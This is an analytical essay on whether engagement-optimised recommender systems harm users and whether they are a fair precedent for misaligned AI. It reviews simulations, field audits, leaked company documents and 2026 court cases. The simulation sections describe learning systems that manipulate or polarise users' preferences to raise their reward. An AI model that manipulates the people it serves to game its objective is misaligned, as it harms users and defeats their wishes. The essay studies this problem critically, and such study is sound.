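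Engineers usually give later rewards less weight by multiplying them by a discount factor, γ. Rants then win only if

0.3 + 0.8γ > 0.5 + 0.5γ

which requires γ to be above about 0.67. A small effect on tastes, or one that takes months to pay off, may therefore not be worth the clicks it costs.

Now suppose the user starts with a 0.55 chance of clicking on a rant. The next-click system will also show rants both nights, and the user's tastes will still shift, but only as a side effect. An outsider who saw the feed and the clicks couldn't tell which kind of system had produced them.

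The difference appears if rants have no effect on tastes. With a starting chance of 0.3, the long-run system would switch to cooking, but with 0.55, both systems would keep showing rants. The guess in the forum discussion is, in effect, that real feeds are like the 0.55 case.

Even the rise to 0.8 might not be a change in taste, since the user may have discovered a commentator they would always have liked. The incentive would be the same either way, because the score depends only on clicks.

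### Simulated users

Researchers have used simulations to test whether learning algorithms act on these incentives. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed that scoring a system only on immediate results may not stop it from acting on them. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own inputs, such as its users' interests. They call an incentive hidden if the behaviour would be rewarded but training wouldn't teach it, and revealed if training would teach it.

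One of their tests is a game in which defecting gains half a point now and loses a whole point in the next round. A learner trained only on the current round should defect, and ordinary learners nearly always did. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many copies and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, although the reward formula hadn't changed. Cooperating led to a higher score in the next round, so copies that happened to cooperate tended to survive the selection.

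Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Showing users an article increased their interest in similar ones, and users who disliked the top article came back less often. Adding the outer loop made predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further and the mix of users change faster. Changes in the mix matter when interpreting real data, because a site's average user can become more extreme when moderates leave, even if nobody's views change. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built these shifts into the simulation, so the result concerns only how much the outer loop increased them.

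Companies run something like an outer loop when they test several versions of a feed and keep the one that brings the most users back. Even if every version scores only the next click, this selection could favour one that happens to shift users' tastes profitably. A two-week test would probably end before much of that benefit arrived. Still, a published scoring formula can't by itself rule out an incentive to shift tastes.

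Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a system with an explicit long-run reward. The system recommended 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They assumed that posts from the opposing side make partisans keener on their own side. This assumption simplifies a finding from research on real social media users.

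The system learned a three-stage strategy. With a left-wing user, it first showed centrist and left-wing posts to find out what the user liked. It then showed mostly right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicked on, before showing left-wing posts for the second half of the sequence. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't use this strategy on centrists, since the simulation gave it no way to polarise them.

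The simulation's numbers show why this could pay. A strongly left-wing user began by clicking on 40 percent of left-wing posts and 10 percent of right-wing ones, so 30 left-wing posts would earn 12 clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans capped click rates at 75 percent. If eight right-wing posts were enough to bring the user to the cap, the total would be

8 × 0.10 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3 clicks

However, a much cruder strategy earned similar rewards by recommending the first ten posts at random and then sticking to whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this makes the result more worrying, because training repeatedly produced the manipulative strategy even though a mostly harmless one was nearly as good. The similar rewards also suggest that a company might lose little by preventing the manipulation.

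The simulation by Carroll and colleagues shows most clearly how engagement can hide a change in tastes. The simulated users' tastes gradually shifted to suit what the feed offered, and users with some tastes were more predictable than users with others. The table gives the total value of the items users chose, judged first by their tastes at the time and then by two other standards.

| Tastes used to judge the items | Next-step system | Long-run system | Long-run system with a penalty |
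|---|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes users would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run system got the most engagement, but with items that had no value by the users' original tastes. The next-step system also shifted users' tastes as a side effect, though less. The last column shows the results with a penalty for moving users away from their original tastes and from those they would have developed with random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting loss of engagement slight, but it was about 30 percent, which a company would notice.

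Carroll and colleagues tested no deployed recommender and no real users, although CITRIS, a University of California research institute, said in a news item that their study had revealed that "certain recommender systems try to manipulate user preferences". The researchers say they chose a set-up in which the long-run system would act on its incentive, and that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation occurs in practice. All three simulations show what an algorithm may learn if recommendations change tastes in a profitable way, but not whether real recommendations do so.

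### Facebook's notifications

Companies have already used long-run training. Carroll and colleagues mention work by YouTube and Meta that used reinforcement learning in recommenders and significantly improved their performance. Facebook described one such system in detail in *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018), a paper about its reinforcement learning software.

Facebook used to decide whether to send a push notification by calculating a weighted sum of predicted reactions, much as X scores posts. For some notifications, Gauci and colleagues replaced this with a system that estimates the long-term value of sending each one and of dropping it. The system's reward increased with activity on Facebook and decreased slightly with every notification it sent. The company retrained it daily on the behaviour of the people who received its notifications, and reported significantly more activity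 and "meaningful interactions".

Horizon also includes a tool that checks whether a problem suits reinforcement learning. One thing it checks is whether the system's actions can change some feature of the user's situation that predicts reward. An incentive to change tastes requires this kind of link, but the feature could be something other than taste, such as how many notifications a person has had that day.

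This deployed system could therefore gain from influencing its users over time, but it is weak evidence for Russell's claim. It could only send or drop notifications that already existed, and Facebook didn't measure what users wanted. It might have increased activity by building a habit of checking the app, or by sending fewer useless notifications so that people didn't learn to ignore them. Gauci and colleagues say that in a related system for people who manage Facebook pages, long-run training helped to identify those who intended to stay active, which sounds more like finding a preference than creating one.

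Outsiders have little newer information. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still calls Horizon the clearest public account of the infrastructure such systems need.

### YouTube and extreme opinions

Most of the field evidence is about YouTube, which critics in the late 2010s accused of leading viewers down "rabbit holes" of ever more extreme videos. Early research partly supported them. *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020) found that someone who clicked on a conspiracy video had a high, though falling, chance of being recommended another. But most of the studies covered in *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* ignored personalisation, so they couldn't show what YouTube would recommend to someone with a particular viewing history.

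A viewer who gets extreme recommendations may have been looking for extreme videos anyway. To separate the effect of recommendations from the viewer's own preferences, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, built bots that copied real people's viewing histories from 2021 and 2022. For each of 125 people, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three chose only from YouTube's recommendations: one took the top video in the sidebar, one a random video from the sidebar, and one a random video from the homepage.

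On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person had. The gap was largest for people who watched a lot of far-right content. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, and far-right recommendations essentially disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage.

Other studies of YouTube since it changed its algorithm in 2019 mostly agree. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, tracked 1,181 Americans in 2020. Viewing of alternative and extremist channels was concentrated among people who already had high levels of gender and racial resentment, many of whom subscribed to them. Non-subscribers rarely saw recommendations for such videos and rarely followed them.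 *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* found that recommendations became slightly more extreme as its test accounts kept following them. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for the most left-wing accounts and from +0.77 to +0.79 for the most right-wing.

This is good evidence that YouTube's recommender wasn't driving ordinary viewers to extremes in the early 2020s. It is much weaker evidence about preference change, because these studies take the user's tastes as given. If recommendations in 2017 had given a man a taste for far-right videos, a study that used a bot to copy his viewing in 2021 would treat that taste as his own, and the recommender would seem to be moderating him.

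*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with 8,883 people in total, that directly tested whether recommendations change opinions. In three of them, participants used a site that looked like YouTube and watched up to five real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, they chose the next from four recommendations. One group was shown three videos from the same side as the last one and one from the opposing side, and a second group was shown two from each side.

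The slanted recommendations raised the liberal share of videos watched by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 among conservatives. If people had picked at random, the change in recommendations alone would have moved these shares by about 12 points. So their choices don't suggest that the slanted feed made them want more videos from their own side. The slanted feed also didn't reliably keep people watching longer. In one experiment, moderates who started with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer, but in another, moderates who started with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes sooner.

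Slanted recommendations hardly changed people's opinions. The only significant effects were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, both in one of the minimum wage experiments. In the fourth experiment, people were shown sequences of increasingly extreme videos, which had no substantial effect on their opinions either. These null results are fairly convincing for the short term, because the first three experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, and the choice of opening video did have some larger effects on moderates.

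However, the average session lasted only 23 minutes. Someone who watches YouTube for half an hour a day watches the equivalent of about 476 such sessions a year. If each session moved their opinion by 0.001 of the scale, which is far too little for these experiments to detect, and none of the effect faded, their opinion would move by nearly half the scale in a year. Much of the effect probably would fade, but a single-session experiment can't measure how much.

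An earlier draft, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), adds that the recommendations, unlike YouTube's, didn't adapt to each person's viewing history. It also discloses that Meta partly funded the work through an unrestricted grant.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reaches a more worrying conclusion, based on a mathematical model and experiments with hundreds of people. The rankings in these experiments changed as participants reacted to them. Liu and colleagues left out this kind of feedback. But if people with extreme views are more active, such a ranking can become more extreme without changing anyone's tastes.

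Audits of newer feeds can't settle the question either. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* used bots to measure a Republican skew in TikTok's recommendations and checked whether views, likes and shares could explain it. This is evidence about what TikTok recommended, but because bots have no preferences, it can't show whether the recommendations change what people want.

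### What would count as evidence

Clicks are also a poor guide to tastes because people deliberately manage their feeds. CloudResearch's *How Users Strategize to Influence Recommendation Algorithms* describes experiments in which people changed their behaviour to influence later recommendations. For example, a Spotify user might skip a song they like so that they don't get too many similar ones.

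A slow response from the recommender isn't evidence of changed tastes either. A study of more than 50,000 Amazon users, republished by HackerNoon, found a rise over time in "barrier to exit", a measure of how much effort users need to get the system to recognise that their tastes have changed. The researchers concluded that it had become harder for these users to change their preferences. But someone's tastes can change while their recommendations stay outdated. The measure also leaves out so many customers that the result may not apply to Amazon's users in general.

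The best evidence so far of a lasting change is probably the seven-week experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, in which the ranked feed made people's opinions more conservative. The feed may have persuaded them, or it may have introduced them to accounts they would have liked anyway. The experiment doesn't show that X's system ranked posts as it did because changing people's opinions raised its score.

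To show that, researchers would need four things:

1. *Random assignment.* Some users get a recommender trained on their next reaction, and others get one trained on engagement over several months but otherwise identical.
2. *A measure of tastes outside the feed.* Before the experiment, at the end and some months later, everyone chooses from the same menu of clearly described videos. The descriptions help to separate a new taste from the discovery that something exists.
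3. *A gain in engagement.* The change in tastes leads people to use the platform more.
4. *A test of the reason.* Engineers retrain the long-run system on simulated users whose tastes recommendations can't change, and check whether it makes different recommendations.

If tastes shifted equally in both groups, the shift would most likely be a side effect. The retraining test follows Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, under which a system exploits user tampering if it would have learned to recommend something different had its recommendations not affected later preferences. The test also answers the question from the forum discussion. If the retrained system still recommended just as many extreme videos, the immediate clicks on those videos would be enough to explain the recommendations.

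No published study of a deployed recommender seems to meet all four conditions. The retraining test would be the hardest, because it requires a realistic model of how users' tastes change. Carroll and colleagues propose learning such a model from records of what people saw and chose, but they have to assume how choices depend on preferences.

Krueger and colleagues suggest a different approach that could avoid modelling users. They rotate several copies of a system among groups of users, so that no copy benefits later from the changes it causes. This nearly eliminated the problem in their simple games but didn't work well on their simulated news site. If a company tried it on a real feed and saw no difference, it therefore couldn't be sure that the incentive had been absent.

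## What company documents, court verdicts and expert reviews can show

People who say social media harms teenagers often rely on evidence other than studies, such as leaked company documents, the March 2026 jury verdict against Meta and YouTube, and the US Surgeon General's warning. These sources support some of the six claims well, but often not the claims people cite them for.

### What staff wrote

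The whistleblower Frances Haugen released thousands of Facebook's internal documents in 2021, and lawsuits have since revealed more from Meta, TikTok and Snap. Haidt and Rausch treat these documents as one of their seven lines of evidence. The table gives some of the passages they quote and the claims each passage is relevant to.

| Company | What staff wrote or said | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | An email to Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, gave the overall goal as "total teen time spent" | Objective |
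| Meta | A senior data scientist worried that aiming for more sessions made the product more addictive "without providing much more value" | Objective, divergence |
| Meta | In a chat between two researchers, one called Instagram a drug and most of its use "mindless scrolling and ads" | Divergence, harm |
| TikTok | An internal research group wrote that compulsive use correlates with anxiety and with loss of empathy and analytical skills | Harm |
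| TikTok | An executive said that children watch because the algorithm is really good, and worried about what they miss, such as sleep | Attribution |
| Snap | A safety employee put user reports of sextortion at around 10,000 a month in 2022 | Harm |

The company documents best support the claim that platforms optimize for engagement. One authentic email is enough to show that managers set a goal for the total time teens spend on the platform, however many other emails cover other subjects. A company-wide goal may not be part of the formula that ranks posts, but published code and engineers' papers show that the formula includes engagement too.

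An employee's opinion that Instagram is a drug is much weaker evidence of harm, because employees often had no better information than outsiders. A member of Meta's data science team sent colleagues a "quick rundown of evidence" that included an experiment in which a month off Facebook improved well-being. This was probably the 2018 trial by Allcott and colleagues, in which case counting both the trial and the message counts one result twice. The TikTok group reported a correlation, which could have the same causes as the correlations in outside surveys.

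The data scientist who worried about addiction also warned that unpredictable rewards, like those of a slot machine, create habits that are especially hard to break. Of all the passages, this one comes closest to the claim about preference change. But the data scientist was applying a general finding from psychology, not reporting a measurement of Facebook's users. People can also have habits they don't want, so a habit doesn't by itself show a change in preferences.

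Haidt and Rausch also quote Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, who said in 2017 that the founders had knowingly exploited "a vulnerability in human psychology". His remark is poor evidence about ranking, because he was talking about likes and comments and had stepped down in 2005, before Facebook had a News Feed.

Lawyers suing the companies picked many of these quotations and wrote the text around some of them. This selection hardly affects the evidence for the objective claim, but it makes the quotations a poor guide to what staff in general believed. Suppose 1 percent of a company's 20,000 employees think its product is a drug. A lawyer with access to everyone's messages could fill a brief with quotations from those 200 people, and the brief would look much the same if 60 percent of the staff agreed with them.

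### What users told the companies

The best-known leaked finding comes from an internal study of Instagram users in six countries. One in three teenage girls said Instagram made their body image issues worse, 22 percent said it improved their body image, and nearly half said neither. Meta replied in 2021 that the result covered only girls who said they had such issues. It added that on the study's 11 other topics, including anxiety and loneliness, girls who were struggling were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt. But Meta's researchers also reported that teenagers, without prompting, blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression.

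All these answers depend on teenagers' guesses about how they would feel without Instagram. Neither a girl who has used it since she was 11 nor the people who ran the survey could observe that. The study also adds little to what outsiders have found by asking similar questions. In the 2024 Pew survey, for example, 34 percent of teenage girls said social media made them feel worse about their own lives.

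Teenagers can report events, such as a stranger propositioning them last week, much more reliably than they can judge what caused their depression. Arturo Béjar, who led research at Instagram and later became a whistleblower, surveyed more than 200,000 users. Among those aged 13 to 15, 13 percent said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, and 28 percent said they had witnessed bullying. These answers are good evidence of direct harm on the platform.

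It does little to show whether recommenders are responsible, because strangers can send such messages whatever order the posts are in. In Snap's documents, staff wrote that drug dealers used the app to reach teenagers they would never have met otherwise, and Haidt and Rausch partly blame Quick Add, a feature that suggests people to connect with. Quick Add is a recommender and may have helped cause this harm, but it is a different system from one that ranks posts by predicted engagement.

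Meta also surveyed more than 1,000 mental health clinicians, and 81 percent said social media made their patients' anxiety disorders worse. Clinicians know their patients well, but they mostly see people who are already ill and seldom meet teenagers whose online friendships kept them from needing treatment.

Internal experiments would be much better evidence than opinions. The best-known example, Meta's Project Mercury, had people quit Facebook for a week, so it tested the whole platform rather than its recommender alone. The companies' routine tests of ranking changes would bear directly on the attribution claim if they also measured users' mental health.

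### What the Los Angeles jury decided

In the first of thousands of similar lawsuits to reach trial, a young woman accused Meta and YouTube of harming her health by making their services addictive. On 25 March 2026 (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026), a Los Angeles jury found both companies negligent and awarded her $6 million (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026; ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

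In California, a person suing for negligence ordinarily has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure was a substantial factor in causing the harm. A substantial factor must be more than trivial, but it doesn't have to be the main cause. The plaintiff has to prove each point to be more likely than not, and at least nine of the twelve jurors have to agree.

The verdict therefore supports the harm claim for one person. A deactivation trial estimates an average effect over thousands of people, which can be completely different from the effect on any one of them. Penicillin, for example, greatly benefits people with infections on average, but it kills a few who are allergic to it, and a jury could rightly find that it killed a particular patient.

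A product can also do a lot of damage without any one victim being able to prove it from statistics. If relative risk (RR) is the depression rate among heavy users divided by the rate the same people would have had as light users, then the chance that heavy use caused a given heavy user's depression is roughly

(RR − 1) ÷ RR

This probability passes 50 percent only when the relative risk is above 2. Haidt and Rausch give a relative risk of depression of 2.65 for British girls who spend more than five hours a day on social media, compared with girls who spend less than one. If the whole association were causal, the probability would be 62 percent. With a relative risk of 1.8 it would be 44 percent, so a typical heavy user would lose a case based only on statistics, even though social media had caused nearly half of all depression among heavy users. The formula leaves out cases where social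 media worsened depression that would have happened anyway. Juries also hear about the plaintiff's own life, which can greatly raise or lower the probability.

According to the headline of Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), experts keep saying that the verdicts' scientific premise is wrong. Their doubts about the average effect are a good reason not to generalise from the verdict, but they don't show that the jury was wrong about this woman.

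Techdirt's point about the law is more useful for judging attribution. Section 230, an American law, largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Techdirt argues that the plaintiffs' lawyers got around it by describing decisions about other people's posts as defects in product design. The lawyers therefore had a strong reason to blame the design, whether or not it did more damage than the posts. "Design" also covers much more than ranking. The two teenagers in the next Los Angeles trial blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which a chronological feed could also have.

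### Settlements and the $25 billion penalty

That next trial ended without a verdict. Meta settled with one of the teenagers shortly before the trial and with the other just after jury selection started in late October. Snap settled with both on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* that a Florida teenager had dropped his case against Meta in July, days before trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap settled with him.

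The largest settlement came in August, about a week into a federal trial in Oakland. Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle with 47 states, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026). The states had accused Meta of deliberately addicting children and of collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Claims Journal later put the total at up to $18 billion, including US territories.

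A company may settle a case that it expects to win. Suppose it sees a 30 percent chance of losing a test case, and a loss would add $1 million to the cost of each of 3,000 similar cases. The expected cost of going to trial is then

0.30 × 3,000 × $1 million = $900 million

before counting bad publicity or an executive's time on the witness stand. So settlements are weak evidence for any of the six claims.

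The August terms show what the states wanted changed. Meta agreed to cap children's daily use, send no push notifications during school hours, limit like counts, and control material about eating disorders and self-harm. The content controls would change what the feed shows, but none of the terms Ortutay lists would stop Meta from ranking the remaining posts by engagement.

In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay an even larger sum, $25 billion. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that the case concerned misleading statements about privacy and grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy harvested Facebook users' data. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) adds that misinformation and hate speech were also at issue. It also reports that the jury counted 43,899,720 violations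 of a consumer protection law, each carrying a fine of up to $5,000, and that the judge reduced the penalty from the resulting maximum of about $219 billion. The ruling, which Meta says it will appeal, is evidence about the company's honesty and has no bearing on whether its feeds make teenagers depressed.

### Why expert reviews disagree

In May 2023 the US Surgeon General's office said there was not yet enough evidence to determine whether social media was sufficiently safe for children, according to Popular Science's *US Surgeon General warns of a ‘profound risk of harm’ for kids*. As Zuckerberg told the Senate, the National Academies' expert review, *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024), found no support for a population-level effect. But it also described possible harms, such as lost sleep, and benefits, such as support for gay and transgender teenagers who get little offline.

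Campaigners and companies quote these reports against each other, but both reports can be right. The Surgeon General's office asked whether anyone had shown that social media was safe, and the Academies asked whether anyone had shown that it changed the health of a population, so when the evidence is thin, the answer is no in both cases.

*Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared the two reports with a third, from the American Psychological Association (APA), which had concluded that social media is not inherently good or bad for young people. Only four of the 617 journal articles cited across the three reports appeared in all of them. Przybylski has a side in this debate, since he co-wrote the 2019 analysis that found a tiny link between technology use and well-being.

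That figure sounds worse than it is, because the reports' reference lists differ so much in length. The Academies cited 527 journal articles and the Surgeon General's office 64. Even if the other two reports had cited all 64, the overlap could have been at most about 12 percent. The reports also cited similar kinds of articles, and Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski conclude that the organisations differed mainly in how they interpreted and presented the research.

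Only 59 of the 355 articles that were mainly about social media used methods that could plausibly show cause and effect. That count probably understates the evidence somewhat, because it seems to leave out nearly all the review articles, some of which may have pooled experiments. The Surgeon General's office, the most alarmed of the three organisations, cited the highest share of studies that could show causation (15 of 49). This is evidence against the idea that its alarm came from relying on weaker studies, although the differences in method between the reports were not statistically significant.

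The reviews are least useful for attributing harm to particular platforms or design features. About 82 percent of the 355 articles dealt with social media or screen time in general, and four looked specifically at TikTok. The APA did claim that one design feature, infinite scroll, is particularly risky for young people, but it cited a study of self-control among Mexican-American teenagers that drew no conclusions about social media. Lawyers have also cited research carelessly. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski describe an analysis by Richards and colleagues, which found that pre-trial filings against social media companies relied selectively on outdated research and narrow samples.

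All three reports came out before Allcott and colleagues published their trial of quitting Facebook and Instagram, and before the 2026 cohort studies. The most recent broad review is Haidt and Rausch's chapter, which they call the case for the prosecution. No neutral review covers the newer evidence yet.

### How much proof is enough?

Haidt and Rausch ask readers to use the civil standard of proof, the "preponderance of the evidence", which means more likely than not. They say it suits civil trials because wrongly finding a defendant liable is not consistently worse than wrongly clearing one, or the reverse. But they think the two mistakes are very unequal here, since wrongly restricting social media would mainly mean that children wait until 16 for an account. On that argument, even the civil standard is too strict for an age limit.

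Let p be the probability that social media is seriously harmful. Let C be the cost of restricting it if it is harmless, and H the net benefit of restricting it if it is harmful. Restricting is the better choice when p × H is larger than (1 − p) × C, which means when

p > C ÷ (C + H)

If C and H are equal, the threshold is 50 percent, as in a civil trial. If H is nine times C, it falls to 10 percent. A parent deciding whether to make a 12-year-old wait another year might reasonably act on a probability that low.

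Critics can accept the formula but dispute how much harm would come from restricting social media or wrongly blaming it. The Academies' committee thought broad restrictions neither practical nor desirable, partly because some teenagers find support online that they lack elsewhere. A wellbeing researcher asked the AI model Claude to critique the chapter and published the response in Replication Index's *World Happiness, Anglo Youth Decline, & Social Media*. Claude argued that wrongly blaming social media could also be very harmful, because it would distract politicians from housing, jobs and inequality.

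The threshold also depends on how well the restriction works. If a law prevents only a tenth of the harm, H falls from nine times C to 0.9 times C, and the threshold rises from 10 to 53 percent. Australia's age limit had reduced the share of children using the platforms by only 4.4 percentage points after about three months. C may also be lower for such a law, since children who ignore a ban lose little by it.

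Claude's critique calls Haidt and Rausch's reasoning about the consequences of error "a policy argument dressed up as an epistemological one". That is fair, because the consequences of being wrong aren't evidence about what is true. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski accept that governments have to act without complete information, and ask researchers to be honest about what remains uncertain. Someone describing the evidence can do this by giving a probability instead of choosing between "safe" and "unsafe".

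The preponderance standard is especially misleading for the full argument that misaligned recommenders caused a crisis in teenage mental health, because that argument needs several claims to be true at once. Suppose the objective and divergence claims are certain. Suppose also that harm is 60 percent likely, that attribution is 60 percent likely if there is harm, and that scale is 60 percent likely if both are true. Each claim would pass the civil standard when taken in turn, but the chance that the whole argument is right would be

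0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216

or about 22 percent.

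## How to use recommender systems as a precedent for misaligned AI

Many arguments about AI don't depend on all of those claims being true. Writers on AI risk use recommender systems as an illustration of how a proxy objective goes wrong, as proof that deployed AI has already caused mass harm, and as a basis for forecasting what stronger AI will do.

| Role | Typical statement | Claims it needs |
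|---|---|---|
| Illustration | A system can be very good at getting clicks and bad at showing people what they value | Objective, divergence |
| Proof of mass harm | Misaligned AI has already damaged a generation's mental health | Objective, divergence, harm, attribution, scale |
| Forecast | Stronger AI will manipulate people to meet its targets, as feeds already do | Objective, divergence, preference change, and a reason to expect stronger AI to behave like a feed |

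Altman's sentence about feeds is an illustration, while Russell's passage ends in a forecast. Harris and Raskin's talk lists the damage from social media as proof, then warns that generative AI will repeat it. Other forecasts need different claims. Someone who predicts that companies will keep deploying AI that serves a profitable proxy doesn't need to show that recommenders change users' preferences, but does need evidence of how companies react when they learn of a problem.

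The illustration is the easiest to defend, and adding teenage depression doesn't strengthen it. Adding it may even backfire, because a reader who learns that researchers dispute the mental health evidence may reject the point about proxies too.

How much one case should change a forecast depends on how much more likely the case would be if the forecast were right:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the forecast is right ÷ chance of it if the forecast is wrong)

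Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that stronger AI will manipulate people on a large scale, as Russell forecasts. Feeds that depart from what users want on reflection are likely either way, say 95 percent if the forecast is right and 90 percent if it's wrong, so learning that they exist raises the estimate only to 21 percent. Proof that a deployed feed had changed its users' tastes because doing so improved the metric it was optimized for might be 50 percent likely if the forecast is right and 20 percent if it's wrong, which would raise the estimate to 38 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why proof of preference change, which has the least field evidence, would support Russell's forecast the most.

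### What Vendrov and Nixon conceded

This difference between roles was central to an exchange about a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon argued that making recommenders serve users' values was one of the best problems to work on. They opened with a list of harms that included damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalisation.

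Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, checked the four links that supported this list. Two led to news articles, which Shah ignores on principle. One led to a study of what users believe about Facebook's algorithm, which Shah thought had nothing to do with damaged relationships. The last led to a paper on phones and cognitive capacity, and Shah asked why anyone should blame recommenders when email could just as easily be the problem. Shah wasn't convinced either way about whether recommenders were a major problem.

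One author replied that they had come to the same view over the past year. In October 2021 they conceded in a note added to the post that the evidence for concrete harms is "quite weak and speculative" and said that the main argument doesn't strongly depend on it.

Their main argument was that work on recommenders would help align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Both problems involve using imperfect feedback to learn what people value, and researchers could test ideas quickly on the billions of people who use feeds. This argument depends only on the objective and divergence claims, so the concession does not undermine it.

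But their estimate of the benefits depended partly on harm. They estimated that people spend about 100 million person-years on recommender-driven services each year, and assumed that aligned recommenders would make that time 1 percent better, which is worth 1 million years of healthy life. They also guessed that the work would reduce AI risk by 0.01 to 0.1 percent. They valued eliminating that risk at 3 billion years of healthy life a year, so the reduction is worth 0.3 to 3 million. On these figures, better recommendations could be a large part of the case for the work, though Vendrov had very low confidence that the numbers meant anything.

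Shah answered that someone who cares about AGI should work on whatever helps most with AGI, which probably isn't recommenders. Shah also thought that without a clear problem to fix, nobody could tell whether a change would help or hurt. For example, if a company trained a feed on users' considered judgments, users might mark down everything that seemed like a waste of time, and the feed would lose the mindless fun that many people were happy with. The same difficulty faces any plan to replace engagement with what people say they were glad to have seen.

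In a separate discussion, Shah criticised Rob Wiblin's interview with Tristan Harris on the *80,000 Hours* podcast. Wiblin pointed out that people blamed WhatsApp for similar harms even though it had no recommender or advertising, which suggested that recommenders weren't the cause. In Shah's paraphrase, Harris agreed that WhatsApp was terrible and was causing mass lynchings, as though this supported his own argument.

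WhatsApp is a useful comparison because people can spread dangerous rumours there by forwarding them to each other. An analyst who finds the same rumours on Facebook therefore can't assume that the ranking put them there. Ranking may still contribute, though, since two apps can do similar damage in different ways.

### The company got the engagement it wanted

Some people object that recommenders aren't misaligned. They argue that Meta wanted engagement and its software produced it, so any harm to users is the fault of Meta's incentives.

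Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish two kinds of alignment in *Aligned with Whom?*. A system is directly aligned if it pursues the goals of the organisation that operates it, and socially aligned if it pursues the goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a developer called Mark builds a recommender to maximise engagement and carries on after finding out that it increases political polarisation, which is a failure of social alignment. In another, Mark is dismayed by the polarisation, and the failure is one of direct alignment because the goal he gave the system left out something he cared about.

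Facebook's 2018 ranking change was meant to show people more from friends and family, but its heavy weight on reshares also spread misinformation. With its "bad for the world" model, by contrast, Facebook knew that the stronger version suppressed objectionable posts, but chose a weaker one because the stronger version made people open the app less often.

The objection is therefore right about some of the harm, which affects the remedy. A technique that made AI do exactly what its operator wanted might have prevented Facebook's mistake in 2018, but it would not have prevented the choice of the weaker model. Korinek and Balwit think social alignment problems need governance, including new norms for AI systems and enforcement of existing norms on the companies that run them.

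The objection also limits what the example can predict. Many AI risk arguments are about systems that act against their makers' wishes, and a feed that earns its maker money is a poor precedent for that. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper whose first author is the same Rohin Shah, uses "misalignment" only for cases where an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend. If the system doesn't know that harm will follow, the paper calls it a mistake. If the harm comes from interactions among many people, companies or systems, and fixing one of them wouldn't have prevented it, the paper calls it a structural risk. The harms people attribute to feeds mostly look like mistakes or structural risks by these definitions, although the categories can overlap and the paper uses "knowingly" very broadly.

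Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, takes a wider view. Lerman accepts that feeds do their assigned task well and argues that this is the problem. Three mechanisms turn accurate predictions into bad outcomes:

1. *What the system can observe.* Quick emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgments, so a system that learns from behaviour mostly learns from those reactions.
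2. *Feedback.* What people see affects what they do, which becomes the data for the next round of training, and small early differences grow.
3. *Collective effects.* Across millions of users, these loops produce results that nobody chose, such as hostility between groups.

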